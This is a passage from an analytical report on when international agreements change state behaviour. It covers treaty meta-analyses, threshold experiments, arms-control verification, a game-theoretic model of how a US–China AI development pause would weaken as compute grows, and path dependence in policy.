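Russia and Estonia were far below their emission limits because their economies had collapsed along with communism. Russia's emissions were already about 30 per cent below the 1990 level when negotiators set its target in 1997, and the rules allowed it to sell the permits it did not need. Canada had accepted a target that would have required a real change, but its emissions were rising.

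### The record across many treaties

A single treaty can be unusual, so researchers have also looked for patterns across many. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reports the widest search so far. Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders that his team went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of a treaty. Only 82 gave enough detail for the team to combine their results. In Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*, one of the researchers said the team analysed 53 treaties.

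The studies covered the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. In the other five fields, the team compared treaties with and without several features that negotiators can choose. Treaties with enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, appeared to work better. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

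Downs and colleagues would expect this if most treaties without enforcement are shallow. But there are several reasons to be cautious about concluding that adding penalties would make a treaty work.

Governments decide which treaties will have penalties. They may accept penalties only when they already intend to comply, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. They may also insist on penalties where the temptation to cheat is strongest, which would make enforcement look less effective than it is. An average across treaties cannot separate these two effects. The team's published research plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed enforcement as a planned comparison, so the researchers did not choose it after seeing the results, but this does not solve the selection problem. Downs and colleagues also observed that strongly enforced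 treaties are rare outside trade, so there may be few examples to learn from.

Countries that join a treaty often differ from those that stay out in ways the treaty did not cause. Poirier and Hoffman report that GATT was associated with less child labour and easier migration, while the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them. If so, the convention attracted some countries whose records were already worsening, and need not have made them worse. The good results for GATT could have a similar explanation, since countries that open their markets may be changing in other ways too.

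The timing of the effects is also ambiguous. Studies found larger effects when they measured from the date of signing than when they measured from ratification or the treaty's entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think negotiating and signing may itself influence governments. But the same pattern would appear if governments signed after they had already decided to change.

The absence of a measurable effect is also weak evidence. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties may simply lack good studies. A treaty that almost every country joins leaves few outsiders for comparison. If the treaty also changes outsiders' behaviour, for instance by making a substitute cheaper, comparing them with members will understate its effect. Both problems would arise with the Montreal Protocol.

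*The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) defends an earlier finding that treaties constrain states. It answers the objection that the states that sign are those already inclined to comply by arguing that a treaty can both attract such states and hold them to their promises. For example, a government that favours restraint may sign partly to make it harder for its successor to change course. The treaty would then seem to have no effect for years, until a less willing government took office.

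### How to tell whether an agreement changed anything

Someone with no stake in the agreement should first forecast what each party would do without it, preferably before the parties sign. The forecast should account for existing trends and plans as well as current behaviour. If the agreement's limit is no stricter than the forecast, compliance doesn't show that the agreement changed anything. Neither SALT I's freeze on American launchers nor Russia's Kyoto target was stricter than what would have happened anyway.

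It also helps to ask who had to give something up to comply. In 1978 governments began to require oil tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, to reduce the oil they discharged into the sea. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, and Downs and colleagues, citing a study by Ronald Mitchell, report that owners had strong reasons not to install them. Nearly all owners installed them anyway, which is good evidence that the rule changed their behaviour.

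An agreement that requires nobody to give anything up can still matter if it moves rivals in an assurance game from racing to restraint. Such an agreement is deep, because it changes what they do, yet easy to keep. Downs and colleagues link depth to enforcement only in games where at least one side is tempted to cheat. So if nobody seems to have sacrificed anything, we have to ask what states would have done without the agreement to find out whether it was empty or solved a coordination problem.

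The last question is whether compliance held when it became more expensive. Oil tankers had discharged at least three times as much oil as earlier rules allowed. New rules required expensive equipment, but they also let ports detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. Compliance improved because breaking the rules cost more than following them. An agreement that has never been tested this way, as may be true of some voluntary commitments by AI companies, could be strong or merely convenient so far.

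The Montreal Protocol has passed only part of this test. Its members replaced the original 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out and continued to comply. But substitutes for CFCs arrived sooner and cost less than expected, so complying became easier even as the rules became stricter. We therefore cannot infer from its record how well a similar agreement would hold if the restraint it required became more expensive every year.

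## What makes a hard agreement possible: known thresholds, verification and time

Penalties and payments helped sustain the Montreal Protocol, but a state may have no way to penalise a rival as powerful as itself. Such rivals are more likely to keep a burdensome agreement if they know where the danger begins, can check on each other, and have time to respond when one of them cheats.

### When everyone knows where the danger begins

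Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied the effect of a known danger threshold in an experiment with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. The students played in groups of ten. Each could buy up to 20 tokens for a common pool, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1 each. Each token in the pool paid every group member €0.05, but if the pool held fewer than 150 tokens at the end, each member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

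Suppose everyone buys 15 tokens. Each student pays €6 and gets back €7.50. A student who buys nothing instead saves €6, but gets €0.75 less from the smaller pool and loses €15 because the group misses its target. So nobody wants to break the agreement alone. But if nobody else buys any tokens, buying is pointless, because one student can buy at most 20 of the 150 tokens needed. Both outcomes are stable and everyone prefers the first, so this is an assurance game.

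In another version, the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 tokens, and a computerised spinning wheel chose it after the students had bought their tokens. Within that range, each extra token lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each student. With the usual €0.05 added, an expensive token costs €1 and returns €0.20 to its buyer, but €2 to the group as a whole. The group would do best to buy all 200, but each student does better by leaving the expensive tokens to others. If everyone does that, the pool can't rise above 100 and the loss is certain, so even the cheap tokens aren't worth buying and the students are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

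Ten groups played each of four versions:

| What the students did not know | Average number of tokens in the pool | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold (100 to 200) | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Not knowing the size of the loss made no significant difference. Rivals may therefore be able to cooperate without agreeing on how bad a catastrophe would be, as long as they agree on the threshold that triggers it and all think it is worth avoiding.

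Students also kept their pledges more often when they knew the threshold. In both of those versions, 98 per cent bought at least as many tokens as they had pledged. When only the threshold was unknown, 82 per cent bought fewer than they had pledged. Students in this version proposed higher targets than the others but bought about half as many tokens. They said afterwards that they had used their proposals to encourage others to contribute.

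Two groups failed even with a known threshold, in each case because one student bought far fewer tokens than promised.

### How much uncertainty is too much

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. If the threshold lies in a range *w* tokens wide, one more token lowers the chance of the loss by 1/*w*. That is worth €15/*w* to the buyer, who also gets the usual €0.05. An expensive token, which costs €1, therefore pays for itself only if *w* is at most 15/0.95, or about 15.8.

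The results changed sharply on either side of that line:

| Possible thresholds | Width of the range | Results for ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 avoided the loss |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 were certain to avoid it, and 6 had at least a 30 per cent chance |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | None avoided it |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | None avoided it |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 1 had a 7 per cent chance of avoiding it |

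The figures in the first and last rows exactly match the 2012 figures, which suggests that they come from the same groups. The new evidence is in the three rows between them.

Better science could have little effect on cooperation for a long time and then a large one. Narrowing the range from 100 tokens to 20 removes four fifths of the uncertainty but leaves the students in a prisoner's dilemma. Narrowing it further, to 10, gets them out of the dilemma. Research into where AI becomes dangerous might have the same uneven effect on governments.

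But the dividing line depends on the size of the potential loss. If each student stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the line would move from 15.8 tokens to about 158, and even the range from 100 to 200 would give an assurance game. Governments that thought a catastrophe would be vastly worse than restraint could therefore have reason to cooperate despite great uncertainty about the threshold. This agrees with the race models, in which a mutual pause is stable if a catastrophe would be bad enough. The experiments did not test larger losses.

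*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes an earlier experiment by Milinski and colleagues (2008) that varied the probability of the loss. Groups of six students started with €40 each and had ten rounds to collect €120 between them. If a group failed, its members had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing whatever they had left.

A student who paid a fair share of €20 in a successful group kept the other €20. If nobody paid anything, each could expect to keep €4 when the probability of loss was 90 per cent, €20 at 50 per cent and €36 at 10 per cent. Cooperation was therefore clearly worthwhile only at 90 per cent, and even then only about half the groups reached the target. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that contributions were higher when the risk was high, but that most groups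 narrowly missed the target, so their members had paid and still faced the loss.

Barrett and Dannenberg got much better results with a known threshold, perhaps because their students could make proposals and pledges first, which few earlier experiments had allowed. Success also cost less, since each student had to spend €6 to prevent a loss of €15 and got the €6 back from the pool.

### What student groups can tell us about AI

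The students were anonymous, had equal resources and played for modest sums. After five practice rounds, each group played for real only once. Governments have more to lose, more time to think and a history with one another, and they answer to people at home who may oppose an agreement. So we can't take "eight groups out of ten" as the chance that an AI agreement would succeed.

However, the reasoning about incentives does not depend on who is playing. The experiments add evidence that people respond to those incentives much as the theory predicts, though not exactly. Students whose best strategy was to buy nothing still put almost 80 tokens in the pool.

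The threshold for AI is harder to identify. The students believed in theirs because the experimenters announced it. Developers disagree about how dangerous more capable systems would be, and the danger may grow gradually, with no sharp threshold. The danger may also depend on how carefully a developer works, so one company could safely build a system that would be disastrous if a less careful company built it.

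Negotiators could set a threshold themselves, for example by limiting the computing power a developer may use to train one model. This would make breaches easier to recognise, but would deter no one unless crossing the threshold had consequences. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, argues that a natural threshold can make an agreement hold without treaty enforcement, because anyone who crosses it suffers. People would have to enforce an arbitrary threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that climate negotiators wanted scientists to determine the threshold because nobody would believe in one that politicians had chosen.

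With AI, the other parties may also be less able to compensate when one fails to do its part. Nine students could have reached 150 tokens without the tenth by buying 17 each. But if a single developer can cause a catastrophe, extra restraint by the others does not prevent it, so they would need to know what that developer was doing.

### Why states resist inspection

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states avoid arms control because inspectors would see too much. A visit to confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons may also show a rival how to attack the base. They find the common explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in.

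Inspections must therefore reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. In an invented example, a state gains 4 by complying, 10 by arming in secret and nothing if inspectors catch it. It complies if the chance of being caught is at least 60 per cent. An agreement is possible if the state can safely accept inspections that catch up to 80 per cent of violations, but not if its limit is 50 per cent.

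In Coe and Vaynman's model, states can always reach an agreement, however tempting it is to cheat, if inspections reveal only whether a state is complying, because an honest state can then open itself completely without risk. Coe and Vaynman treat the cost of running inspections as negligible, which is reasonable when the alternative is a war or a long arms race.

The theory has been tested on three periods that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship. Spies could miss a few thousand extra tons on an American aircraft carrier, but not a whole extra ship. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors, since reservists and civilian aircraft factories could quickly go to war.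 Britain refused to admit them. Its officials feared that inspectors would discover what one minister called "the bareness of the cupboard", meaning how few supplies the country had.

Iraq had suspended its programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it went on obstructing inspectors. To be sure that the programmes had ended, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden the weapons. The same office protected Saddam, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he still had something to hide. Coe and Vaynman believe that the two sides would have avoided the 2003 war if inspections had not threatened the regime, which is a strong claim because the decision to go to war had several causes.

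The INF treaty suggests that narrower inspections can make verification acceptable to both sides. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept such inspections at their own sites either. In the second round, the two sides agreed to much narrower access. Inspectors could monitor one missile factory with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type, without revealing the design of other missiles.

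Another remedy is an independent inspector who tells each side only whether the other has complied. But both sides must trust the inspector to be competent and impartial, and to keep their secrets.

### Where AI fits among other technologies

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make this problem worse. They compare 24 kinds of weapons and weapon platforms by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and a close look exposes more secrets if the technology is widely used.

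| | Limited range of uses | Wide range of uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military uses easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: several agreements | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on spying or limited access |
| **Military uses hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology and satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

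Vaynman and Volpe call the last of these groups a "dead zone". The only agreement they find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

A technology can move between groups. Early satellites had a few distinct uses, and in 1967 governments banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one, and armies and businesses had come to depend on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

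Missiles, by contrast, became easier to limit by agreement. A proposed freeze failed in 1964, when the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and nuclear missiles with similar rockets from similar pads. By the time of SALT I, the missiles were in underground silos and American intelligence could tell them apart from space rockets. Coe and Vaynman attribute the improved prospects for a deal to better satellite surveillance, while Vaynman and Volpe stress the changes to the rockets themselves. Both probably helped, and one pair of negotiations can't show which mattered more. Classifying the technologies also takes a good deal of judgement, and only five fall in the dead zone.

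The comparison leaves out components such as microprocessors, but most of the excluded technologies would fall into the dead zone. Advanced AI seems to belong there too. The same data centre can answer customers' questions one week and train a more dangerous model the next, and its owner may serve hospitals, banks and the armed forces.

An agreement need not cover all of AI. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets countries build reactors, and inspectors check that nobody diverts fissile material to weapons. For AI, inspectors could monitor large clusters of specialised chips. But nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy, so their inspectors learn little about anything else, whereas inspectors in a data centre might be exposed to commercial secrets, customers' data and military work.

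### Checking how rivals use computing power

Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement concentrate on compute, the processing power used to train and run models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) outlines a recent one, Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Under Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause in 2035, when AI had reached the level of the best human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each country would declare its compute, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Developers could train models only in audited clusters and would have to make their research transparent.

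Inspectors would have to look for hidden chips as well as misuse of declared ones. They could compare each side's declaration with manufacturers' sales records, and look for large data centres by their size and electricity use. Inside a declared site, they could examine records of past training runs and repeat a small part of a run to check whether the records were genuine. Researchers have also proposed sensors, or features built into the chips, that would show what kind of work the chips were doing without revealing the model. Such a device would resemble the sensor at the Soviet missile factory.

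Better algorithms would weaken these tools by letting a small hidden cluster do work that once needed a large one, and a government might tamper with equipment in its own buildings. In the preprint, Gan asks how quickly the proposed checks would have to detect cheating and whether both countries would still think them worth the cost, but leaves open how well the checks would work in practice.

### Why a pause could become harder to keep

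In Gan's model, a pause in AI development becomes harder to keep over time, unlike the Montreal Protocol. One of two countries is six months ahead of the other. Both stop developing more capable systems, but their compute keeps doubling every six months.

A follower that secretly resumed work on the first day of the pause would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. This is longer than its six-month lag because the follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress by learning from the leader's work, and has less to learn as the gap closes. If it started a year into the pause, it could use four times as much compute and would catch up in 8.61 months. If it started after two years, it would need 5.74 months. The gap between the two countries' systems would look the same throughout the pause, but the leader's response window, the time it has to act before the breach becomes decisive,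 would have shrunk by more than half.

To see when this would end the agreement, Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If one country cheats and succeeds, it gets 3.2 and the country that waited gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country resumes development and both get 1. If *q* is the chance that they catch it in time, the expected payoff from cheating is *q* + 3.2(1 − *q*). This is no higher than the 2.5 from pausing when *q* is at least about 32 per cent, so a country then complies.

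Inspectors detect a secret programme at an average rate of *m* findings a month, so their chance of detecting it within a response window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). For this chance to reach 32 per cent, *mw* must be at least 0.383, so halving the window doubles the monitoring required.

Monitoring that produces *m* findings a month lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Each country gains 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with a race, so neither will accept a reduction larger than that. This limits monitoring to about 0.056 findings a month. At that rate the window must last at least 6.89 months, a minimum that Gan calls the critical window.

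| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Cost of the monitoring needed | Can both countries support the agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but doing so would cost more than each country gains from the agreement. Plan A's pause would last 60 months.

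Changes to the terms or the circumstances move the date:

| Change to the example | Last month in which both can support the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader takes one month to resume development | 14.8 |
| The leader takes two months to resume development | 10.9 |
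| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |

Safety research makes the pause safer, so each country has more to gain by keeping the agreement and less reason to break it. A window of 5.44 months is then enough. When monitoring costs half as much, the length of the pause, 36 months in the example, sets the limit at 31.8 months, because a breach begun any later could not succeed before the planned restart.

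A standard that was strict enough at the start could later become useless. If the agreement required inspectors to detect cheating within a year, they could meet that standard by discovering in month 22 a programme that began in month 12. By then the follower would already have overtaken the leader.

The window shrinks only because compute keeps growing. Gan's equations imply that if the countries also stopped adding chips, and inspectors could confirm this, the catch-up time would stay the same throughout the pause. But the countries also want chips for ordinary business, so they would have to give up more under this agreement.

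### Why similar rivals have less time

A follower that relies on the leader's discoveries slows down as it catches up, but one with plenty of its own compute does not. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at Gan's prices the agreement could not start. At half those prices the agreement could start, because a window of 3.45 months would be enough.

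If the two countries were equally capable, either would be ahead as soon as it cheated, so an agreement could last only if a small lead was worth little. If a lead became decisive only after the cheating country had made as much progress as a full-speed programme makes in its first 12 months, both countries could support the agreement until month 12.4. If six months of such progress were enough, they could never support it.

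How long an agreement lasts also depends on what each side expects from a race. Gan's main example assumes that each side would end up with half the control over the resulting technology. If the leader expected 55 per cent, the follower would gain less from cooperating and be more tempted to cheat, and the agreement would last only until month 10.8. At 60 per cent, it would last until month 2.9.

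These results suggest that evenly matched rivals may not find it easier to agree. They may be more willing to accept equal terms, but they will also have less time to react if one of them breaks those terms.

### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan's paper is a preprint, and its dates are not forecasts. Its payoffs are assumptions, and Gan says no evidence guides the values it gives to survival and control. The calibration is illustrative and relies partly on judgements by the AI Futures Project, including the follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time. The leader's opportunity to cheat can also affect how long the agreement lasts. The main example gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond to a breach by the leader, but the agreement could end at month 12.4 if that window shrank as compute grew.

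The game's definition of successful cheating is also open to question. The game treats the leader as beaten once the follower overtakes it, but in the same calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day still loses the longer race, because the leader resumes development after 36 months and reaches the most advanced level first. Cheating is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead, perhaps to attack or coerce the leader.

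Deterrence in the model is also weaker than a nervous government might want. A 32 per cent chance of detection makes cheating unprofitable, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. To reduce the chance of success to 10 per cent on the first day, each country would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the danger of revealing military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman think has prevented so many agreements. If including that danger doubled the cost of monitoring for both countries, they could not support the pause even at the start.

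An agreement is harder to sustain if a race is either too dangerous or not dangerous enough. The main example assumes a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race and 10 per cent if both pause. In the scenario that supplies the catch-up times, the figures are 80 per cent for a race and 2.3 per cent for a three-year pause. A race would then be so dangerous that a leader who discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than resume development. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it from cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race would be safe enough to make the leader's threat to resume development believable, and the agreement could last from then until month 10.4. But if a race carried only a 28 per cent risk, cooperation would be worth so much less that the countries could support the agreement only for the first few days.

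## How early decisions become hard to reverse

In Gan's model, a pause becomes harder to keep as the countries add computing power. A rule or technical standard, however, often becomes harder to remove over time because people come to rely on it. Social scientists call this path dependence, meaning that later outcomes depend on the order and content of earlier decisions. Where path dependence is strong, a small effort can shape a new rule, but a much larger effort may fail to change it ten years later.

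### Increasing returns

A technology has increasing returns if each person who adopts it makes it more attractive to the next. The economist Brian Arthur modeled how such technologies compete in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and published the best-known version of his model in 1989. He began with an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and nobody cares which side of the road to use. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, all the other drivers choose it too.

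Here is a version of his model with invented numbers. Two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time. Half the users naturally prefer A by 9 points, and the other half prefer B by the same amount. Each earlier user of a technology makes it worth 2 points more. Each new user chooses whichever technology is worth more to them on arrival and never switches. An observer knows all this but can't predict which kind of user will arrive next.

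While neither technology leads by more than four users, people follow their own taste. Once A leads by five, its lead is worth 10 points, so everyone from then on chooses A, even people who naturally prefer B. On average it takes 25 users for one technology to get five ahead, and at the start each is equally likely to do so.

Winning users back becomes more expensive as A's lead grows. A subsidy of just over 1 point would persuade the people who naturally prefer B to choose it again when A leads by five, but the subsidy would have to exceed 41 points when A leads by 25.

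The winner may also be the worse technology. Suppose everyone has the same tastes and chooses between two technologies, A and B. A is worth 10 points to its first user and gains 1 point with each user, while B starts at 8 and gains 3. If everyone used B, the third user and all later ones would be better off than if everyone used A. But the first user picks A because it is worth more at that point, which widens its lead over the unused B, so A is also the better option for each later user.

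These results depend on increasing returns. A technology with diminishing returns, such as hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out, tends to share the market. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* explains, in the language of probability, that the barriers that trap the leader under increasing returns push it back under diminishing returns. Arthur also assumed that nobody owned either technology. If B had an owner, the owner could give it away to early users until it caught up. A campaigner can do something similar by paying the first few governments or companies to adopt a standard.

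### An urn that fixes its own future

The Pólya urn shows how quickly early events can determine the outcome. An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, then repeats this many times. The share of red balls eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent.

The final share of red balls is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12. After *n* draws, the number of red draws is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to *n*, so the share of red balls has a variance of *n*/(12(*n* + 2)). The draws so far have therefore settled *n*/(*n* + 2) of the final variance, leaving 2/(*n* + 2) open. The first draw settles a third of the variance and the tenth about 1.5 per cent, after which only a sixth is still open.

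Now suppose someone can add extra red balls. The expected final share of red always equals the current share, so we can work out how many extra balls it takes to raise it from one half to two thirds. The last column assumes that the urn holds equal numbers of each colour before the extra balls are added.

| Draws so far | Share of the final variance still open | Extra red balls needed |
|---|---|---|
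| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 2 |
| 10 | 17% | 6 |
| 98 | 2% | 50 |

In the urn model, halving how much of the outcome is still open to change doubles the effort needed to make the same change. Change never becomes completely impossible, but the outcome is locked in once changing it would take more effort than anyone is willing to make.

Time in the urn model is measured in draws, so a field in which governments and companies make many decisions a year will settle faster than one in which they make one each decade. Nobody can say how many draws AI governance has had. The model also starts with neither colour having an advantage. If one option is so much better that it would win from any starting point, increasing returns will help it win sooner, but early decisions won't affect which option wins.

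### Why political decisions persist

In *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics*, Pierson (2000) applied this reasoning to government and argued that some courses of action become almost impossible to reverse. He looked for the same causes in politics that economists had found in technology.

Suppose a government makes AI developers report accidents on a standard form. It spends money on hiring staff and building a database, and would lose most of that money if it switched to another system. Officials and companies learn to use the form well. Other governments adopt it so that they can compare figures. Eventually the staff who run the database and the firms that sell reporting software have a reason to defend the form, even if a better one exists.

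Pierson thought politics was especially prone to path dependence. Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson's Path Dependence)* (2008) lists his four reasons. Political success depends on collective action, so people are reluctant to leave an established party or campaign for one that others may not join. Institutions are everywhere in politics, and a company cannot opt out of a law the way a customer can stop buying a product. People in power can use their authority to gain more of it. Politics is also complex and hard to observe, so a bad policy can survive for years without voters realizing that it is failing.

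But a rule can also create opponents. If the accident form is expensive to fill in, the companies that have to use it may organise against it, and they may be richer than its defenders. Whether a rule becomes stronger over time depends on which group has more to gain from fighting over it.

Political scientists who study path dependence often divide history into long stable periods and short unsettled ones called critical junctures. In *The Study of Critical Junctures*, Capoccia and Kelemen define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. "Short" is relative to how long the effects last, so a juncture could take several years.

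By this definition, a critical juncture need not produce any change. A moment when leaders had a real chance to adopt a new system but decided against it also counts. *The Study of Critical Junctures* treats contingency as the key feature, meaning that events could have gone differently. This makes it easier to claim that a moment is a critical juncture than to identify one. A campaigner who makes that claim about the present should be able to name at least two decisions that the people in charge might really make.

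### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why early decisions are hard to make, even if they matter most. When a technology is new, it is easy to change but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is so much a part of economic life that changing it is slow and expensive.

Suppose a government must choose between two safety rules and thinks the first has a 60 per cent chance of being the right one. Adopting that rule now costs 1, and replacing it if it proves wrong costs another 6. If the government waits until it knows which rule is right, the cost is 4, because by then companies will have designed their systems without a rule to follow. Acting now has an expected cost of 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.4, which is less than the cost of waiting, so the government should act now. But if replacing the wrong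 rule would cost 10, acting now has an expected cost of 5, and the government should wait.

The choice therefore depends on how easily the rule can be undone, which is partly up to the people who write it. Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer options that are easy to correct. That advice is harder to follow when a rule has to last to be useful. An international agreement that any member can leave at a week's notice is easy to correct, but it gives the other members little confidence.

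### Was QWERTY a mistake?

The most famous example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that the QWERTY layout, which dates from the 1870s, had beaten better ones because it came early. Typists learned the layout most offices used, so offices kept buying machines with that layout. *Path Dependence* calls the general mechanism a network externality, meaning that a technique becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. By the time August Dvorak patented a rival layout in the 1930s, too many people had learned QWERTY for his to catch on.

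IIASA, the research institute in Austria that issued Arthur's paper, also presents QWERTY as a layout that won without being the most efficient. It adds the example of the VHS video cassette, which beat a technically better rival, Beta.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the keyboard story in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that much of the evidence for Dvorak's layout came from a badly designed wartime US Navy study, in which Dvorak was probably involved. A more careful government study in 1956 found no case for retraining typists. If the two layouts are about equally good, the survival of QWERTY did no harm.

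Liebowitz and Margolis also argued more generally that a choice can last for a long time without being inefficient. Suppose a better keyboard would save a company $300 per typist, but retraining each typist costs $500. The company is right to keep QWERTY, even if everyone wishes the first manufacturers had chosen differently. Keeping an old choice is wasteful now only if a known alternative would be worth the cost of switching. Liebowitz and Margolis thought such cases were rare in markets, because anyone who spots one can make money by organising the switch.

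That last argument is weaker for public policy. A company that designs a better keyboard can sell it, but nobody can profit in the same way from replacing a bad treaty. Still, anyone who calls an AI rule an inefficient relic has to name a better rule and show that it would be worth switching to. And for people deciding now, a choice that would be regrettable but too hard to undo is one to avoid, whether or not economists would call its survival inefficient.

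### What close votes show

We can't learn how long decisions usually last from examples such as QWERTY, because people remember the ones that stuck. Comparing laws that passed with proposals that failed isn't enough either. Popular proposals are more likely to pass and to remain in force, so the difference between the two groups would partly reflect how popular the proposals were.

The Stanford economist Zach Freitas-Groff tested whether passing a policy makes it more likely to be in force decades later. His study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), covers more than 800 state policies that Americans voted on in close referendums since 1900. Using a regression discontinuity design, he compared measures that passed or failed within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. Chance events such as the weather on polling day could easily have decided whether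 one of these measures got 49.6 or 50.4 per cent, so the winners and losers should have been alike, on average, in everything except the result. If many more of the winners are in force decades later, passing them must have made the difference.

Passing a measure raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, nearly 80 per cent of the measures that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with nearly 40 per cent of those that had narrowly failed. Many of the failed measures passed in the first few years or decades after their defeat, but few did after that. Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern in smaller samples of legislation and of referendums in other countries.

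People who evaluate political campaigns have often assumed that a victory only brings a policy forward by about five years. For a reporting system that would prevent $100 million of harm a year, those five years are worth $500 million. If a victory instead makes the system 40 percentage points more likely to be in force, and that gap lasts for a century, it adds at least 40 years on average, worth $4 billion. The larger estimate assumes that the system stays useful for the whole century. Freitas-Groff notes that a policy can remain in force after it has stopped serving its purpose. Advanced AI might also make many of today's rules irrelevant.

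The design estimates the effect of passing a measure that was already on the ballot and had about even support. A measure with much broader support would be more likely to pass eventually even if it failed at first, and in Freitas-Groff's simulations the effect after 100 years is about a quarter smaller where support is above 55 per cent. The effect of running a campaign that nobody else would ever run is larger, around 60 percentage points, because it includes cases where the proposal would never have reached the ballot. This estimate relies on the strong assumption that passing a measure has the same effect on the first attempt as on later ones.

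Defeated campaigners can also try again. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, used the same design to study local American votes on protecting land. Places where a measure narrowly failed later held about 0.5 more referendums than places where one narrowly passed, and approved about 0.28 more. Later votes therefore made up for just over a quarter of the narrow defeats.

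Freitas-Groff explains this persistence differently from Pierson. He found no sign that people changed their minds once a policy was in place or that policies built up their own support. The explanation that best fit his evidence was that people stopped paying attention. A referendum comes when interest in a subject is unusually high, and once that interest fades, few people try to repeal what passed or revive what failed. His results are good evidence that policies last, but not that increasing returns are the reason.

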